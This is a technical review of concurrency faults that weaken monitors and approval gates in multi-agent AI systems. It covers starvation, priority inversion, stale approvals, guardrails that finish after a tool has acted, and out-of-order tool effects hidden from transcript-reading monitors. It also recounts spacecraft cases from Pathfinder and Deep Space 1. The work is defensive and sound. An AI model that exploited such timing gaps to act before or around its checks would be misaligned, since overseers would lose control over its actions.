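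Even when ageing prevents starvation, tasks can still wait a long time. The researcher She simulated ten agents with 280 turns in total. An ordinary priority queue starved 220 of the turns. The researcher's own scheduler, which periodically promotes long-running tasks, starved none, but 269 turns still ran more than 30 seconds late. This scheduler also removed hung tasks, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from promotion.

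Reserved capacity gives the firmest limit on waiting time. If one model slot is reserved for the monitor, the monitor waits for a slot only until its own previous call finishes, whatever the subagents do. However, the reserved slot is often idle. Cloud providers sell such reservations, and Lee and colleagues list tiers from Azure and Google that guarantee a certain throughput. But a reservation covers only one resource, so a monitor with its own model slot can still starve while it waits for the repository lock.

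A time limit on the wait does not fix starvation. If the limit expires before the check has answered, the scaffold needs a rule for whether the action may go ahead.

### Scheduling whole tasks

Mainstream model-serving software such as vLLM and SGLang handles calls in order of arrival, according to *Justitia* (2025). No single call starves under that rule, but an agent makes many calls in a row and joins the back of the queue each time. If each call waits 20 seconds, a task of 30 calls spends ten minutes in the queue.

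*Autellix* (2025) therefore gives each call a priority based on the history of the whole program that made it. Calls go into a small number of queues, and a call that uses up its time allowance moves down to the next one. The design favours short programs, so *Autellix* rejects the simplest form of ageing, in which the server promotes every call that has waited past a threshold. Calls from long programs would then interrupt short ones. A monitor fits this scheme poorly because it is one very long program made up of short, urgent checks. If the server counted all the monitor's calls together, they would probably sink to the lowest queue. Treating each check as a new program would avoid this.

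The scheduler *Astraea* (2025) tries to minimise a workflow's total completion time, including time spent waiting for outside services. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best schedule quickly in every case, so practical schedulers rely on rules of thumb. *Justitia* aims for a short average completion time but also limits how much worse any agent can do than it would with an equal share.

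Optimising for average performance can leave some agents far behind. Lee and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with 18 agents at a time on one graphics processor. They compared first-come, first-served scheduling with a policy that kept each agent's cached text in memory while the agent waited for a tool. The policy cut the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0, because returning agents could resume at once. But the 99th-percentile slowdown, which only the worst-off 1% exceed, rose from 6.6 to 10.7, because agents without a place in memory had to wait for one. On another set of sessions, Continuum, a more refined version of the policy, reached up to 3.5 times the throughput of first-come, first-served. Its 99th-percentile slowdown rose from 3.5 to 25.5 as more agents ran at once, which an operator monitoring only throughput would have missed.

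Waiting affects short jobs most, because a given wait is a larger multiple of their length, and a monitor's checks are usually short. Lee and colleagues' system, Duru, keeps a running score for each agent and serves those furthest behind first. Once an agent's score passes a threshold, Duru admits it even if memory is full. Duru reduced the 99th percentile by an average of 44.4%, while throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of that of existing systems. Setting the threshold too low makes matters worse, because each forced entry can push out another agent's cached text.

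Duru speeds up agents that have fallen behind, but the most urgent agent may be one that has only just asked for a resource. Operators can account for urgency by ranking the components, but ranking creates a different problem.

### Priority inversion on Mars

Priority inversion occurs when an urgent component has to wait for a less urgent one. Priority here means order of service; a low-authority instruction overriding a high-authority one is a goal conflict. Some inversion is unavoidable. For example, if a less urgent component has locked a file to write to it, a monitor that needs the file has to wait until the write finishes. The delay becomes serious when a third component, ranked between the two, keeps the lock holder from running, because the monitor then also waits for work that has nothing to do with the file.

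This happened to NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft in 1997. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is a first-hand account by the leader of its software team. The spacecraft's single processor exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. A scheduling task set up each exchange, and a distribution task passed on the results. Both had very high priority. Every cycle, the scheduling task checked whether the distribution task had finished and reset the computer if it had not. A low-priority weather task sometimes held a lock that the distribution task also needed. The lock was hidden inside an operating-system function that both tasks used for messages.

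1. The weather task took the lock. It was just about to release it when several medium-priority tasks interrupted it.
2. The distribution task woke up, tried to send new weather data and had to wait for the lock.
3. The medium-priority tasks went on running, so the weather task could not complete the release.
4. The scheduling task found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

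The spacecraft kept all the data it had already collected, but each reset delayed the rest of that day's activities until the next day. Reeves adds in the 1999 article *Priority Inversion* that the team took less than 18 hours to reproduce the fault in the laboratory, diagnose it and identify the likely fix. They switched on an option called priority inheritance, which the operating system's maker had left off to improve performance.

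Tests before launch had missed the fault because it appeared only when the weather instrument was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. Data rates on Mars were higher than the best case in the tests. The engineers had seen the problem before landing, but they could not reproduce it and had more pressing work.

### Priority inheritance with agents

*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) analyses priority inheritance as a remedy for priority inversion. While a component holds a lock that a more urgent component is waiting for, the holder runs at the more urgent component's priority. If the holder is itself waiting for a second lock, the component holding that lock also inherits the priority.

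Suppose the release system also has a log summariser, which has the lowest priority. It has locked the error log to condense old entries and needs one more two-second model call to finish. The monitor, which has the highest priority, now needs the lock to read the log. The coding subagents, which rank in between, have just taken the only model slot and have enough calls queued to occupy it for 600 seconds.

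| Arrangement | Monitor's wait for the log |
|---|---|
| No inheritance | 600 + 2 = 602 seconds |
| Inheritance, and the scaffold can interrupt a coding call | 2 seconds |
| Inheritance, no interruptions, no coding call longer than 30 seconds | At most 30 + 2 = 32 seconds |
| Inheritance, no interruptions, one coding call of 600 seconds | 602 seconds |
| A second slot for the monitor only, no inheritance | 602 seconds |
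| A second slot for the monitor, which the summariser can borrow | 2 seconds |

Without inheritance, the coding subagents outrank the summariser, so their calls go first. If more coding work arrives, the monitor's wait has no limit and the inversion turns into starvation. With inheritance, the summariser is next in line for the slot, but this helps only if the slot becomes free soon. Reserving a second slot for the monitor works if the summariser inherits the right to use it along with the priority. Otherwise the reservation does nothing, because the monitor can't read the log yet and the summariser isn't allowed to use the slot.

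The inheritance rule in the 1990 paper has a mistake that a scaffold should not copy. When a component releases a lock, the rule returns the component to the priority it had when it took that lock. Suppose the summariser locks the error log and then an archive, and the monitor then asks for the log. When the summariser releases the archive, the rule returns it to low priority, even though the monitor is still waiting for the log. A correct version recalculates the priority from the components still waiting.

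### The priority ceiling protocol

Priority inheritance does not prevent deadlock, and short waits can add up. Sha and colleagues show that a component may have to wait once for each less urgent component or once for each lock, whichever is fewer. Suppose the monitor needs both the error log and the repository. If the summariser can hold the log for 60 seconds and the coding subagent can hold the repository for 90, the monitor may wait 150 seconds.

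The priority ceiling protocol removes both problems. Each lock has a ceiling, the priority of the most urgent component that might use it. A component can take a lock only if its priority is strictly higher than the ceilings of all locks that other components currently hold. Otherwise it waits, and the component blocking it inherits its priority.

Sha and colleagues prove that a component then waits for at most one critical section of a less urgent component. A critical section is the work done between taking a lock and releasing it. In the example, both locks have the monitor's priority as their ceiling. While the summariser holds the log lock, the coding subagent cannot take the repository lock, so the monitor never finds both locks taken. Its longest wait is 90 seconds instead of 150.

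The protocol also prevents deadlock. In the altered release system, which deadlocked over the repository lock and the test server, suppose the reviewing subagent ranks above the coding subagent. Both resources then have the reviewing subagent's priority as their ceiling. Once the coding subagent has the lock, the reviewing subagent cannot take the server, because its priority does not exceed the lock's ceiling. The coding subagent can then take the server when it needs it and finish. However, a component sometimes has to wait for a resource that nobody is using. A scaffold would also have to implement the protocol itself, because, according to Florida State University's *Priorities and Mutual Exclusion*, POSIX and Linux do not support it.

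### Whether the assumptions hold for agents

Sha and colleagues prove their results for a single processor that always runs the most urgent ready task. They also assume that each task never pauses itself and releases its locks by the time it ends. Agent systems only partly meet these conditions.

Setting the ceilings requires a list of the components that might use each lock, but a coding agent chooses its files as it works. The scaffold can build the list from permissions, since a subagent without access to the deployment records will never lock them. This list will include components that never use the lock, so some ceilings will be higher than necessary. The guarantee still holds, but components will wait longer.

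Inheritance also requires the scheduler to know which component to speed up. This is easy if the scaffold records a single owner for each lock, but harder when many components can read a file at once and a writer has to wait for all of them. In *SuperPass*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this problem on Android phones, where up to 24 readers at a time held up the thread that responds to the user. There were fewer than eight readers in 98% of cases, so they tracked only a limited number. A rate limit has no holder to speed up, so the monitor can only wait for the allowance to refill.

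The ceiling protocol limits a wait to a number of critical sections, not a number of seconds. If a component calls a model while it holds a lock, the section lasts as long as the call, and a retry makes it longer. Short sections make inversion much less of a concern. *Unfair by design* (2026), a study of database scheduling, could not produce a lasting inversion under its standard workload because background tasks never held a lock for long. It showed a severe case only in a specially built test, where the holder needed four seconds even without interference. A scaffold can keep its sections short by releasing the lock before each model call and taking it again to write the result, though the data may have changed by then.

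Pauses weaken the bound further. Sha and colleagues show that a component that pauses n times may have to wait for n + 1 critical sections. An agent pauses at every tool call, so a monitor that makes 20 tool calls in one check could wait for 21 critical sections. At 90 seconds each, the waits would total 31.5 minutes.

Priority inheritance assumes that an urgent task can take over the processor at once, and this assumption causes the most trouble. On Android, inheritance shortened 99.9th-percentile delays by only 15.6% on average. The scheduler there also considers how much processor time each thread has already had, so a thread with raised priority may still have to wait. At the same percentile, threads needed up to 171 microseconds for the work they did while holding a lock, but waited up to 183 milliseconds for a processor, about 1,000 times as long. Similarly, if a scaffold marks the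 summariser's call as urgent, the call will not run any sooner if the model server ignores the mark.

A server that runs *Autellix* can pause a call in progress, though it may have to move the cached text out of the graphics processor's memory and back. A scaffold that uses someone else's server can usually only cancel the call and lose the work. The framework OpenClaw lets users choose how to handle messages that arrive during a run. In one mode, a new message waits until the current tool calls have finished, so a monitor's warning could be delayed by a ten-minute build. In another, the message aborts the run. OpenClaw also interrupts certain runs that stop showing progress, but this doesn't help when a run is busy but slow.

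### Evidence from deployed systems

Nobody appears to have measured priority inversion in deployed agent systems. The claim that it happens there, at least in the three-component form that reset Pathfinder, is inferred from classical theory and from agent systems meeting the same conditions. Lee and colleagues measured starvation with real agent sessions, but they replayed the sessions on their own servers and did not rank the agents by urgency.

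The closest case is a complaint that She found among reports from OpenClaw users. A high-priority message from a user waited more than six hours because background tasks had taken every slot. The system became unresponsive at least six times in 12 hours, and users had to restart it. This is priority inversion in the broad sense, since urgent work waited for less urgent work. But the report describes no lock and no third component, so priority inheritance might not have helped. Reserving a slot for user messages probably would have helped.

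Studies of other software don't show how common the problem is among agents. It was frequent on phones, where one app's main thread was held up for more than a millisecond 207 times in a minute, but it hardly occurred in the database outside a special test. Agents probably take locks less often than phone apps do, but they hold a lock far longer if they keep it during a model call. To measure the problem, a scaffold would have to record when each component requested, obtained and released each lock, and which component had the model slot during that time. Pathfinder's software included a tracing tool of this kind, and Reeves writes that the team could never have found the fault without such tools.

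## Checks that are out of date when the action happens

A gate that gets every resource it needs on time can still fail to protect the system if the state it checked changes before the action happens. The approval is then a stale check. Security researchers call this fault a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. In the classic case, a program checks a file's permissions and then opens the file by name. If the name comes to refer to a different file between those two steps, the program opens a file whose permissions it never checked.

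### A release nobody approved

In the release system, the deployment tool looks up which version the reviewing subagent approved and deploys that version. Suppose a developer simplifies this. The approval becomes a yes-or-no flag on the repository, and the tool deploys whatever version is current when it finds the flag set. The following can then happen:

1. The reviewing subagent takes the repository lock, reads version 7, tests it, sets the flag and releases the lock.
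2. The coding subagent takes the lock, saves version 8 with a fix for a different bug, and releases the lock.
3. The deployment tool finds the flag set and puts the current version, now version 8, on the live service.

Both subagents used the lock correctly, yet the system broke its one rule, because nobody had reviewed version 8. A lock protects the files only while a subagent holds it. The reviewing subagent could keep the lock until the deployment is over, but then all coding would stop during the approval, which could take hours if a person also has to agree.

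Checking again just before acting shortens the gap between check and action from minutes to perhaps a fraction of a second, but doesn't close it. The approval now records the number 7, and the tool compares it with the current version number before deploying the current version. This catches version 8 if it has already been saved. But the comparison and the deployment are still separate steps, and if the coding subagent saves version 8 between them, the tool deploys it and breaks the rule.

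To close the gap, the approval has to name one exact version, preferably by a fingerprint computed from the files, so that nobody can reuse the label for different contents. The comparison and the deployment also have to be atomic, so that no other component can act between them. The tool could hold the repository lock for the few seconds it needs to compare the fingerprints and copy the files. It could also fetch version 7 by its fingerprint instead of fetching the current version, so that the arrival of version 8 doesn't change what gets deployed.

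A tool that fetches by fingerprint still needs an atomic comparison, because the approval can change too. If the reviewing subagent finds a fault and withdraws its approval just after the tool has checked for it, the tool deploys a version that is no longer approved. If the tool confirms the approval and deploys in one atomic step, a withdrawal before that step stops the deployment, and a later one calls for a rollback.

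Designers also have to decide whether an approved version must still be the latest one to be deployed. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and the coding subagent saves a new version every 15 minutes. If only the latest version can be deployed, every approval is out of date by the time it arrives, and the system never deploys anything. Deploying the approved version anyway avoids this, but the live service runs slightly older code.

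### How much a second check helps

The best measurements of the gap between check and action come from web-browsing agents. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites that change while the agent works. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed this task and every other task in which a value changed or a time limit expired.

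Three of the agents coped with pages whose layout shifted, because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen. This is the same idea as deploying version 7 by its fingerprint. Selecting by identity did not help with the ticket, because the button was the same and only the price had changed.

Jiang and colleagues built a defence that records changes to the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if it finds any. They added it to an agent that had failed in all 14 cases, ran each case ten times, and saw no failures. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The defence leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, compared with about ten seconds of planning.

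Whether that is good enough depends on the action. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average. Out of 10,000 actions, about 165 would run into a change during a ten-second gap, and about two during a gap of 0.13 seconds. Two errors hardly matter if they are wrong clicks on a news site, but they might if they are unreviewed deployments. The defence also stops some actions needlessly, because a refreshed advertisement can count as a change. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers accept a precondition with an action and carry out the action only if the precondition still holds. That would be an atomic comparison, which browsers do not currently offer.

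An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), looked at agents that handle email, calendars and bank accounts. The researchers labelled 56 of 66 ordinary tasks as involving reading something and later acting as if it had not changed. One of their defences merges the reading tool and the acting tool into one, so that the model does not have to run between the two steps. This cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The merged tool is atomic, as they describe it, only if nothing else can change the data during those 0.07 seconds.

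Their other results are weaker. All their defences together reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could be due to chance. An automatic detector caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, though a better model would not remove the gap between two tool calls. There is still little research on this kind of race. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only these two studies of it.

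### What an approval has to cover

An approval that names the exact action can still be out of date if circumstances change before the action happens. Peng (2026) gives an example in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both checks run while the total is still 9, so both transfers are approved and the team ends up spending 11. Comparing fingerprints of the transfers would not catch this, because neither transfer changed after its approval and they involved different accounts.

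Peng calls this stale authorization, or stale approval when the delay comes from a person deciding. The proposed requirement is a form of serializability, in which the outcome must match some order where the system checks each action against the budget immediately before carrying it out. Whichever transfer goes first, the other then fails its check. A system can meet the requirement by reserving the credit while a request is pending, or by checking the budget again when the approval arrives. A reservation ensures that an approved request can go ahead, but it prevents others from using that credit in the meantime. With a second check, the system may refuse a request that a person has just approved.

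A similar problem can arise with the approval procedure in OpenAI's toolkit. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. The application can store a run that is paused for approval and resume it days later. The stored request still refers to order 123, so the tool receives the same request that the approver saw, but the order may have shipped in the meantime. The procedure in the guide doesn't include a step for rechecking the order, so the programmer has to build that check into the tool.

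Several designs from 2026 tie approvals to actions more tightly. *Guarded Commits* (2026) explains why agents make this necessary. The person who approved a code change used to carry it out with their own credentials. Now an agent may hold the credentials while the person reads the change somewhere else, so the agent can act without approval. A log entry recording that Alice approved does not solve this, because it does not identify what she approved.

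In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval gives the system the right to perform one action once, under stated conditions. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is void. Because the system uses up the right before it pays, a retry cannot pay the invoice twice. *HGC* (2026) puts a similar check immediately before the system sends a request, and warns that leases are no substitute for it. A lease is a lock that expires after a set time, and a worker that stalls for longer than that may resume and act as if it still held the lock.

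These designs are simplest when one service both stores the approval and performs the action. When the jobs are split between two services, neither can check the approval and perform the action in one step. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) handles this with a reservation derived from the approval. The acting service uses up the reservation in the same step as its write. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists seven recent systems that move security checks closer to the moment of execution, and does not present exact-action binding or freshness as new in themselves. Designers seem to agree that checks should happen close to execution, but there is much less evidence from systems in daily use.

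*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company MewDesign develops its commercial design product with coding agents. Each approval names the approver, the action, the target and one exact version. It works only once, and any new version voids it. Five changes reached the point where the workflow ties an approval to a version. Three went on to a test release, and two stopped before they were merged. In one documented case, a new version arrived after the approval, and the workflow blocked reuse of both the approval and the old test results.

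Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not atomic. Another component can still act after an agent reads the state but before that agent writes its result. They have too few cases to show how often this happens.

### Verdicts that arrive late

Even a check that examines the right thing cannot prevent an action if its result arrives after the action happens. This is a risk with the input guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit, which run alongside the model by default. Suppose a guardrail takes four seconds to classify a request, but the model calls an email tool after two seconds and the email is sent half a second later. When the guardrail rejects the request, the toolkit halts the run, but the email has already been sent.

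The default is faster because the model does not have to wait. OpenAI's *Guardrails* recommends the blocking mode to those who "prefer safety and cost over latency". A scaffold could combine the two by letting the model start at once but holding its first tool call until the check passes. A rejected request would then waste some tokens but have no outside effects. If the check takes two seconds and the model needs three to choose a tool, the call goes out after three seconds, as it would with no check, whereas full blocking would delay it to five.

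Users can also see a model's answer before the checks on it finish. A separate guardrails library from OpenAI includes one example that streams the answer while the checks are still running, and another that checks the whole answer before showing it. With streaming, the user may already have read, copied or acted on a passage that the checks then reject.

Other guardrails in the toolkit run at fixed points. A guardrail on a tool's output runs after the tool has finished, so it can hide the result from the model but cannot undo what the tool did. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so they do not examine what that agent passes to a second. Tool guardrails cover functions the programmer has defined in the toolkit, but not the built-in tools that run shell commands, edit files or control a computer. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that creates the side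 effect. For the release system, that means the deployment tool should enforce the rule itself, whatever checks ran earlier.

### Khan's four anomalies

Stale approvals belong to a wider family of faults. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a multi-agent system's work as a series of operations, each with three phases. In the read phase, an agent records the values of the shared items it reads and the list of available tools. In the generation phase, the model decides what to write and which tool to use. In the write phase, all of the operation's changes to the shared store take effect at once. Khan measures time by counting completed operations.

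Khan defines four anomalies and used an automatic search to find an example of each. The traces below apply them to the release system.

| Anomaly | Definition | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads an item, another agent writes a different value to it, and the first agent then completes its own write | The reviewing subagent reads version 7. The coding subagent saves version 8. The reviewing subagent marks the repository as approved. |
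| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that was available when it read the list but is gone when it writes | The planner chooses an old deployment script. An operator removes the script. The planner calls it. |
| Causal cascade | An operation survives although it depends on another operation that the system has undone | The coding subagent saves version 8. The reviewing subagent reads and approves it. The scaffold undoes version 8, but the approval remains. |
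| Tool-effect reordering | One operation issues two or more effects in one order, and they take place in a different order | The planner requests a database update and then a switch of live traffic. The traffic switches first. |

For stale generation, let r and w be the times at which an operation reads and writes. Operation i is stale with respect to operation j, by a different agent, if

r(i) < w(j) < w(i)

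and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote to the same item. In the trace, the reviewing subagent reads at time 0, the coding subagent writes at time 1 and the reviewing subagent writes at time 2.

The faulty release described earlier does not meet this definition or any of the other three. The reviewing subagent reads at time 0 and sets the flag at time 1, before the coding subagent saves version 8 at time 2. The deployment tool then reads the flag and the new version, and deploys at time 3. In each operation, no other agent writes between the read and the write. The approval goes stale between the review and the deployment, although each is sound by itself. A detector for stale generation would therefore miss the fault unless it treated the two as one operation.

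The definition can also flag harmless cases, since an agent might have made the same decision with the newer value. Khan tested this by giving models both values in turn. In a task that required setting the priority of a support ticket, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, it changed for a reviewing agent in all 43 cases, for an engineering agent in 18 of 33, and for an editing agent in none of 100. The reviewing agent's result probably overstates the problem for gates. In all the recorded cases, the agent had read an item before anyone had written to it, and a review of an empty document is almost bound to change once text is added.

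### Faults reproduced in real software

Khan also looked for such faults in widely used software. A bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, made a to-do list that was visible during a run disappear at the end. Deer-flow is built on LangGraph, a framework whose steps share state. By default, LangGraph keeps only the last value written to each item. A late step returned an update with no value for the list, which replaced the tasks that earlier steps had collected. Khan reproduced the loss on an unmodified copy of LangGraph. Two tasks vanished under the default rule, and both survived when Khan added deer-flow's own function for merging updates.

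Deer-flow's developers had trouble with the same fix because another component declared the list with an incompatible type. This is a lost update in the sense that one write erased another, but it is weak evidence about concurrency because the step that erased the list comes after the steps that filled it, so the loss does not seem to depend on timing. Khan does not claim that this case meets the definition of stale generation.

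An experiment with Letta, a framework in which agents can share a block of memory, shows the effect of timing more clearly. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four agents to add a line to the same block at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, leaving an average of one per round. Letta's documentation warns of such losses and advises giving each agent its own section.

The most worrying result for safety checks is that tool calls in LangGraph can take effect out of order. ToolNode, the part of LangGraph that runs the tool calls a model requests, starts all the calls from one turn at once, so a fast call can take effect before a slower one listed earlier. Khan gave models a task with five steps that had to happen in order, from creating a database to switching on live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several calls at once in all 30 trials, and the effects came out of order in 22.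 Llama 3.2 requested several at once in three of its 30 trials, and the effects came out of order in two of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one call at a time, so the problem never arose.

We can infer little about real deployments from these rates, because Khan simulated the tools' effects and chose how long each one took. When all the tools took equally long, their effects happened in order. But the framework, the models' requests and the way ToolNode orders results were real. ToolNode returns results in the order in which the model requested them, so the transcript showed the correct sequence in all 33 turns with several calls, including the 24 in which the effects had happened in another order. A monitor that reads only the transcript would have found nothing wrong. Running the calls one after another removed the fault in all 33 cases, though the turn then takes as long as all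 the calls combined.

Khan did not find a deployed framework in which stale generation between agents arises naturally. LangGraph and Letta both refresh the shared state when an agent starts to generate, which removes most opportunities for it. However, issues or proposed changes in 34 outside projects mentioned the error LangGraph raises when two steps write to the same item at once. That count excludes silent losses, which produce no error message to search for.

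### How many failures are concurrency failures?

In Khan's tests with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three different tasks. Khan presents these figures as a test of the detector and says they do not measure how common the fault is. Khan built the 1% and 100% tasks to give extreme results. In the 1% task, a planner and an executor took strict turns, so they had almost no chance to interfere with each other. In the 100% task, an editor and a reviewer both had to read the same document before either wrote to it, which guaranteed stale generation. In the 35% task, a chain of three agents handled a support ticket.

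A further test used six scenarios modelled on the public examples of two popular frameworks. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario where agents shared a workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the five scenarios without shared data. Khan concedes that this contrast follows largely from the definition of stale generation, which requires data that several agents can change. The result still suggests that the fault can be common where such data exists, even if nobody has designed the task to provoke it.

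Yang and colleagues make the much broader claim that many failures people blame on poor coordination or communication are really concurrency problems. They base part of their case on MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems. In MAST, 36.9% of failures fall under "inter-agent misalignment", and Yang and colleagues say the root cause is stale reads and inconsistent state.

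Khan reads the same taxonomy, MAST, in almost the opposite way, as describing failures of thinking and coordination, such as agents that repeat steps or act against their own reasoning. Such taxonomies largely omit concurrency faults because current benchmarks seldom make agents compete for shared data.

To test this, Khan ran the detector on MAST's published records. Khan could convert 600 of the runs to the required format, but not the other 642. The detector found no stale generation in the 600, which puts the rate among such runs below about 0.6%. Few of them involved the kind of shared data in which the fault can occur, but the result still counts against attributing the whole 36.9% to stale reads. It does not refute the broader claim, because Khan's conversion treats only tool calls as reads and writes, whereas Yang and colleagues also count messages. Their account would cover an agent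 that acts on a plan just before a correction arrives, but Khan's detector would miss it.

Such cases can be sorted by whether the failure depends on the order of events. An agent that ignores a correction it has already received would fail in any order, so better scheduling cannot help. If the correction arrived too late, a different order would have avoided the failure. MAST's category probably includes both kinds, and relabelling it does not show how many there are of each.

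Experiments that change only how agents share their work are better evidence. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a system that gives each coding agent its own copy of the files and checks for conflicts when it merges the results. It scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% when the agents were not isolated and 57.2% for a single agent. Interference apparently made the team worse than one agent. But isolation recovered only about a sixth of the points the team had missed without it, so most of the shortfall had other causes, at least on that benchmark.

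## Missed signals

A check can examine the right version and finish in time but still have no effect if its signal is missed. A missed signal is a warning or verdict that no component acts on, either because the intended receiver was not waiting for it or because there is no receiver. In the release system, a missed approval from the reviewing subagent only delays version 7, but a missed halt order from the monitor lets a faulty deployment continue.

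The best-documented case is the Remote Agent, an AI system that took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. Much like a modern agent system, it had a planner, concurrent tasks, locks and a monitor, though it contained no language model. It stopped within a day because of a missed signal. NASA researchers had found an error of the same form in another part of its code two years earlier.

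### The Remote Agent

Operators usually control a spacecraft with detailed, timed commands. The Remote Agent accepted goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of photographing certain asteroids over the next week while running the engine 90% of the time. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task down into commands and ran many tasks at once. A diagnosis program compared the commands with sensor readings to detect failures, and suggested repairs.

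Tasks could conflict, as when one tried to turn the camera on while another tried to turn it off. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how the executive prevented this with a lock table. A task had to lock a property, such as "camera on", in the table before bringing it about.

A lock keeps other tasks away from the camera but can't stop the camera from failing, so the executive also kept a database of the properties that actually held on board. A property counted as broken if the table listed it as locked and achieved but the database showed it no longer held. Every task that relied on it then had to stop.

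The monitor was a daemon, a background program that looked for broken properties. It slept most of the time and woke whenever the table or the database changed.

### The lost wake-up

Changes could also happen while the daemon was awake and checking. To catch these, the programmers gave the table and the database each a counter that went up with every change. Before going back to sleep, the daemon added the two counters and compared the total with the one it had stored. If the total had changed, it ran another check.

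This looks safe but leaves a gap. Suppose the stored total is 41:

1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no broken properties.
2. It adds the counters, gets 41 again, and moves on to the instruction that puts it to sleep.
3. Before it gets there, the camera switches off unexpectedly. The total rises to 42, and the database sends out a signal to wake the daemon. The daemon is still awake, so the signal does nothing.
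4. The daemon goes to sleep.

Programmers call this a lost wake-up. The counter recorded the change, but the daemon won't read the counter again until something wakes it. Meanwhile, the task that needs the camera continues without it. The next change to the table or the database would wake the daemon, which would then find the broken property. The error delays the warning, and the delay has no fixed limit.

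A lost wake-up resembles a stale check because the daemon acts on its finding that nothing has changed after that finding has become false. The repair is also similar. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the test and the wait in one critical section so that no other task could run between them. If the camera fails before this combined step, the daemon reads the new total and stays awake. If it fails afterwards, the daemon is already asleep and the signal wakes it.

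The wait has to end the critical section at the same moment that it puts the daemon to sleep. Otherwise no other task could enter the section to send the signal. A cruder remedy would be a timer that woke the daemon every minute, leaving the gap open but limiting the delay to a minute.

### What the 1997 analysis found

Havelund and colleagues found the lost wake-up in April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development. They used SPIN, a model checker, which searches all the reachable states of a finite model for violations of a stated property. When SPIN finds a violation, it prints the steps that led to it.

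The researchers checked two requirements. First, a task must release all its locks before it ends. Second, whenever a property breaks, every task that relies on it must eventually end, either by itself or because the daemon stops it. They found five errors. Three, including the lost wake-up, violated the second requirement, and one violated the first. The fifth made the program run some code twice, which was harmless.

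In the error that violated the first property, the signal arrived but interrupted a task's cleanup. The programmers had written cleanup code to release a task's locks if the daemon interrupted its main work, but they had not protected the cleanup itself. If a property broke just as a task was about to release its lock on that property, the daemon interrupted the release, and the task ended with the lock still in the table.

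An agent scaffold that halts a subagent can leave a lock behind in the same way. To prevent this, the scaffold can wait until the subagent has released its locks before halting it, or keep its own record of which subagent holds each lock and release the locks of any subagent that has ended.

The researchers spent about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model. Checking the model took about one week. Versions of the model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN searched each one in at most 20 seconds.

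The search was exhaustive only for the model. Havelund and colleagues simplified the program by hand, limited the number of tasks and properties, and did not prove that their simplifications preserved every error, so they acknowledge that they may have left some out. All the errors they reported were present in the real program, and its developers said that testing would not have found them. A model checker's error report is easier to trust than a clean result because someone can compare the reported steps with the real code. The same limit applies to the models that researchers now build of language-model agents.

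### The deadlock in flight

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, gives the flight team's account of the Remote Agent's run on Deep Space 1. The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17, 1999. At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop as planned. The executive was stuck, although the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then ended the run.

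By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, took turns by sending each other events. Each tested for a new event and went to sleep if there was none, with no critical section around the two steps:

1. The first thread tests for a new event from the second and finds none.
2. The second thread sends its event. The first is not asleep yet, so the event doesn't wake it.
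3. The first thread goes to sleep.
4. The second thread waits for an event from the first, which the first will send only after it wakes up.

The error has the same form as the one in the daemon, but its effect is worse. Any later change on the spacecraft would have woken the daemon. Here, the only thread that could send the next event was also waiting, so the lost wake-up caused a deadlock.

The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. According to Nayak and colleagues, the two threads had gone through thousands of such races on the ground without a deadlock. But if the fault occurs at a constant rate, 300 hours without it are still compatible with a rate as high as one per 100 hours (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, the chance of at least one deadlock in 20 hours of flight is 18%.

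The deadlock rate may also have been higher in flight than in testing. The timing of concurrent tasks depends on the operating system and what else is running, and Havelund and colleagues write that testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred. More testing on realistic equipment would have been difficult because one of the most realistic test systems could run only ten tests in four weeks.

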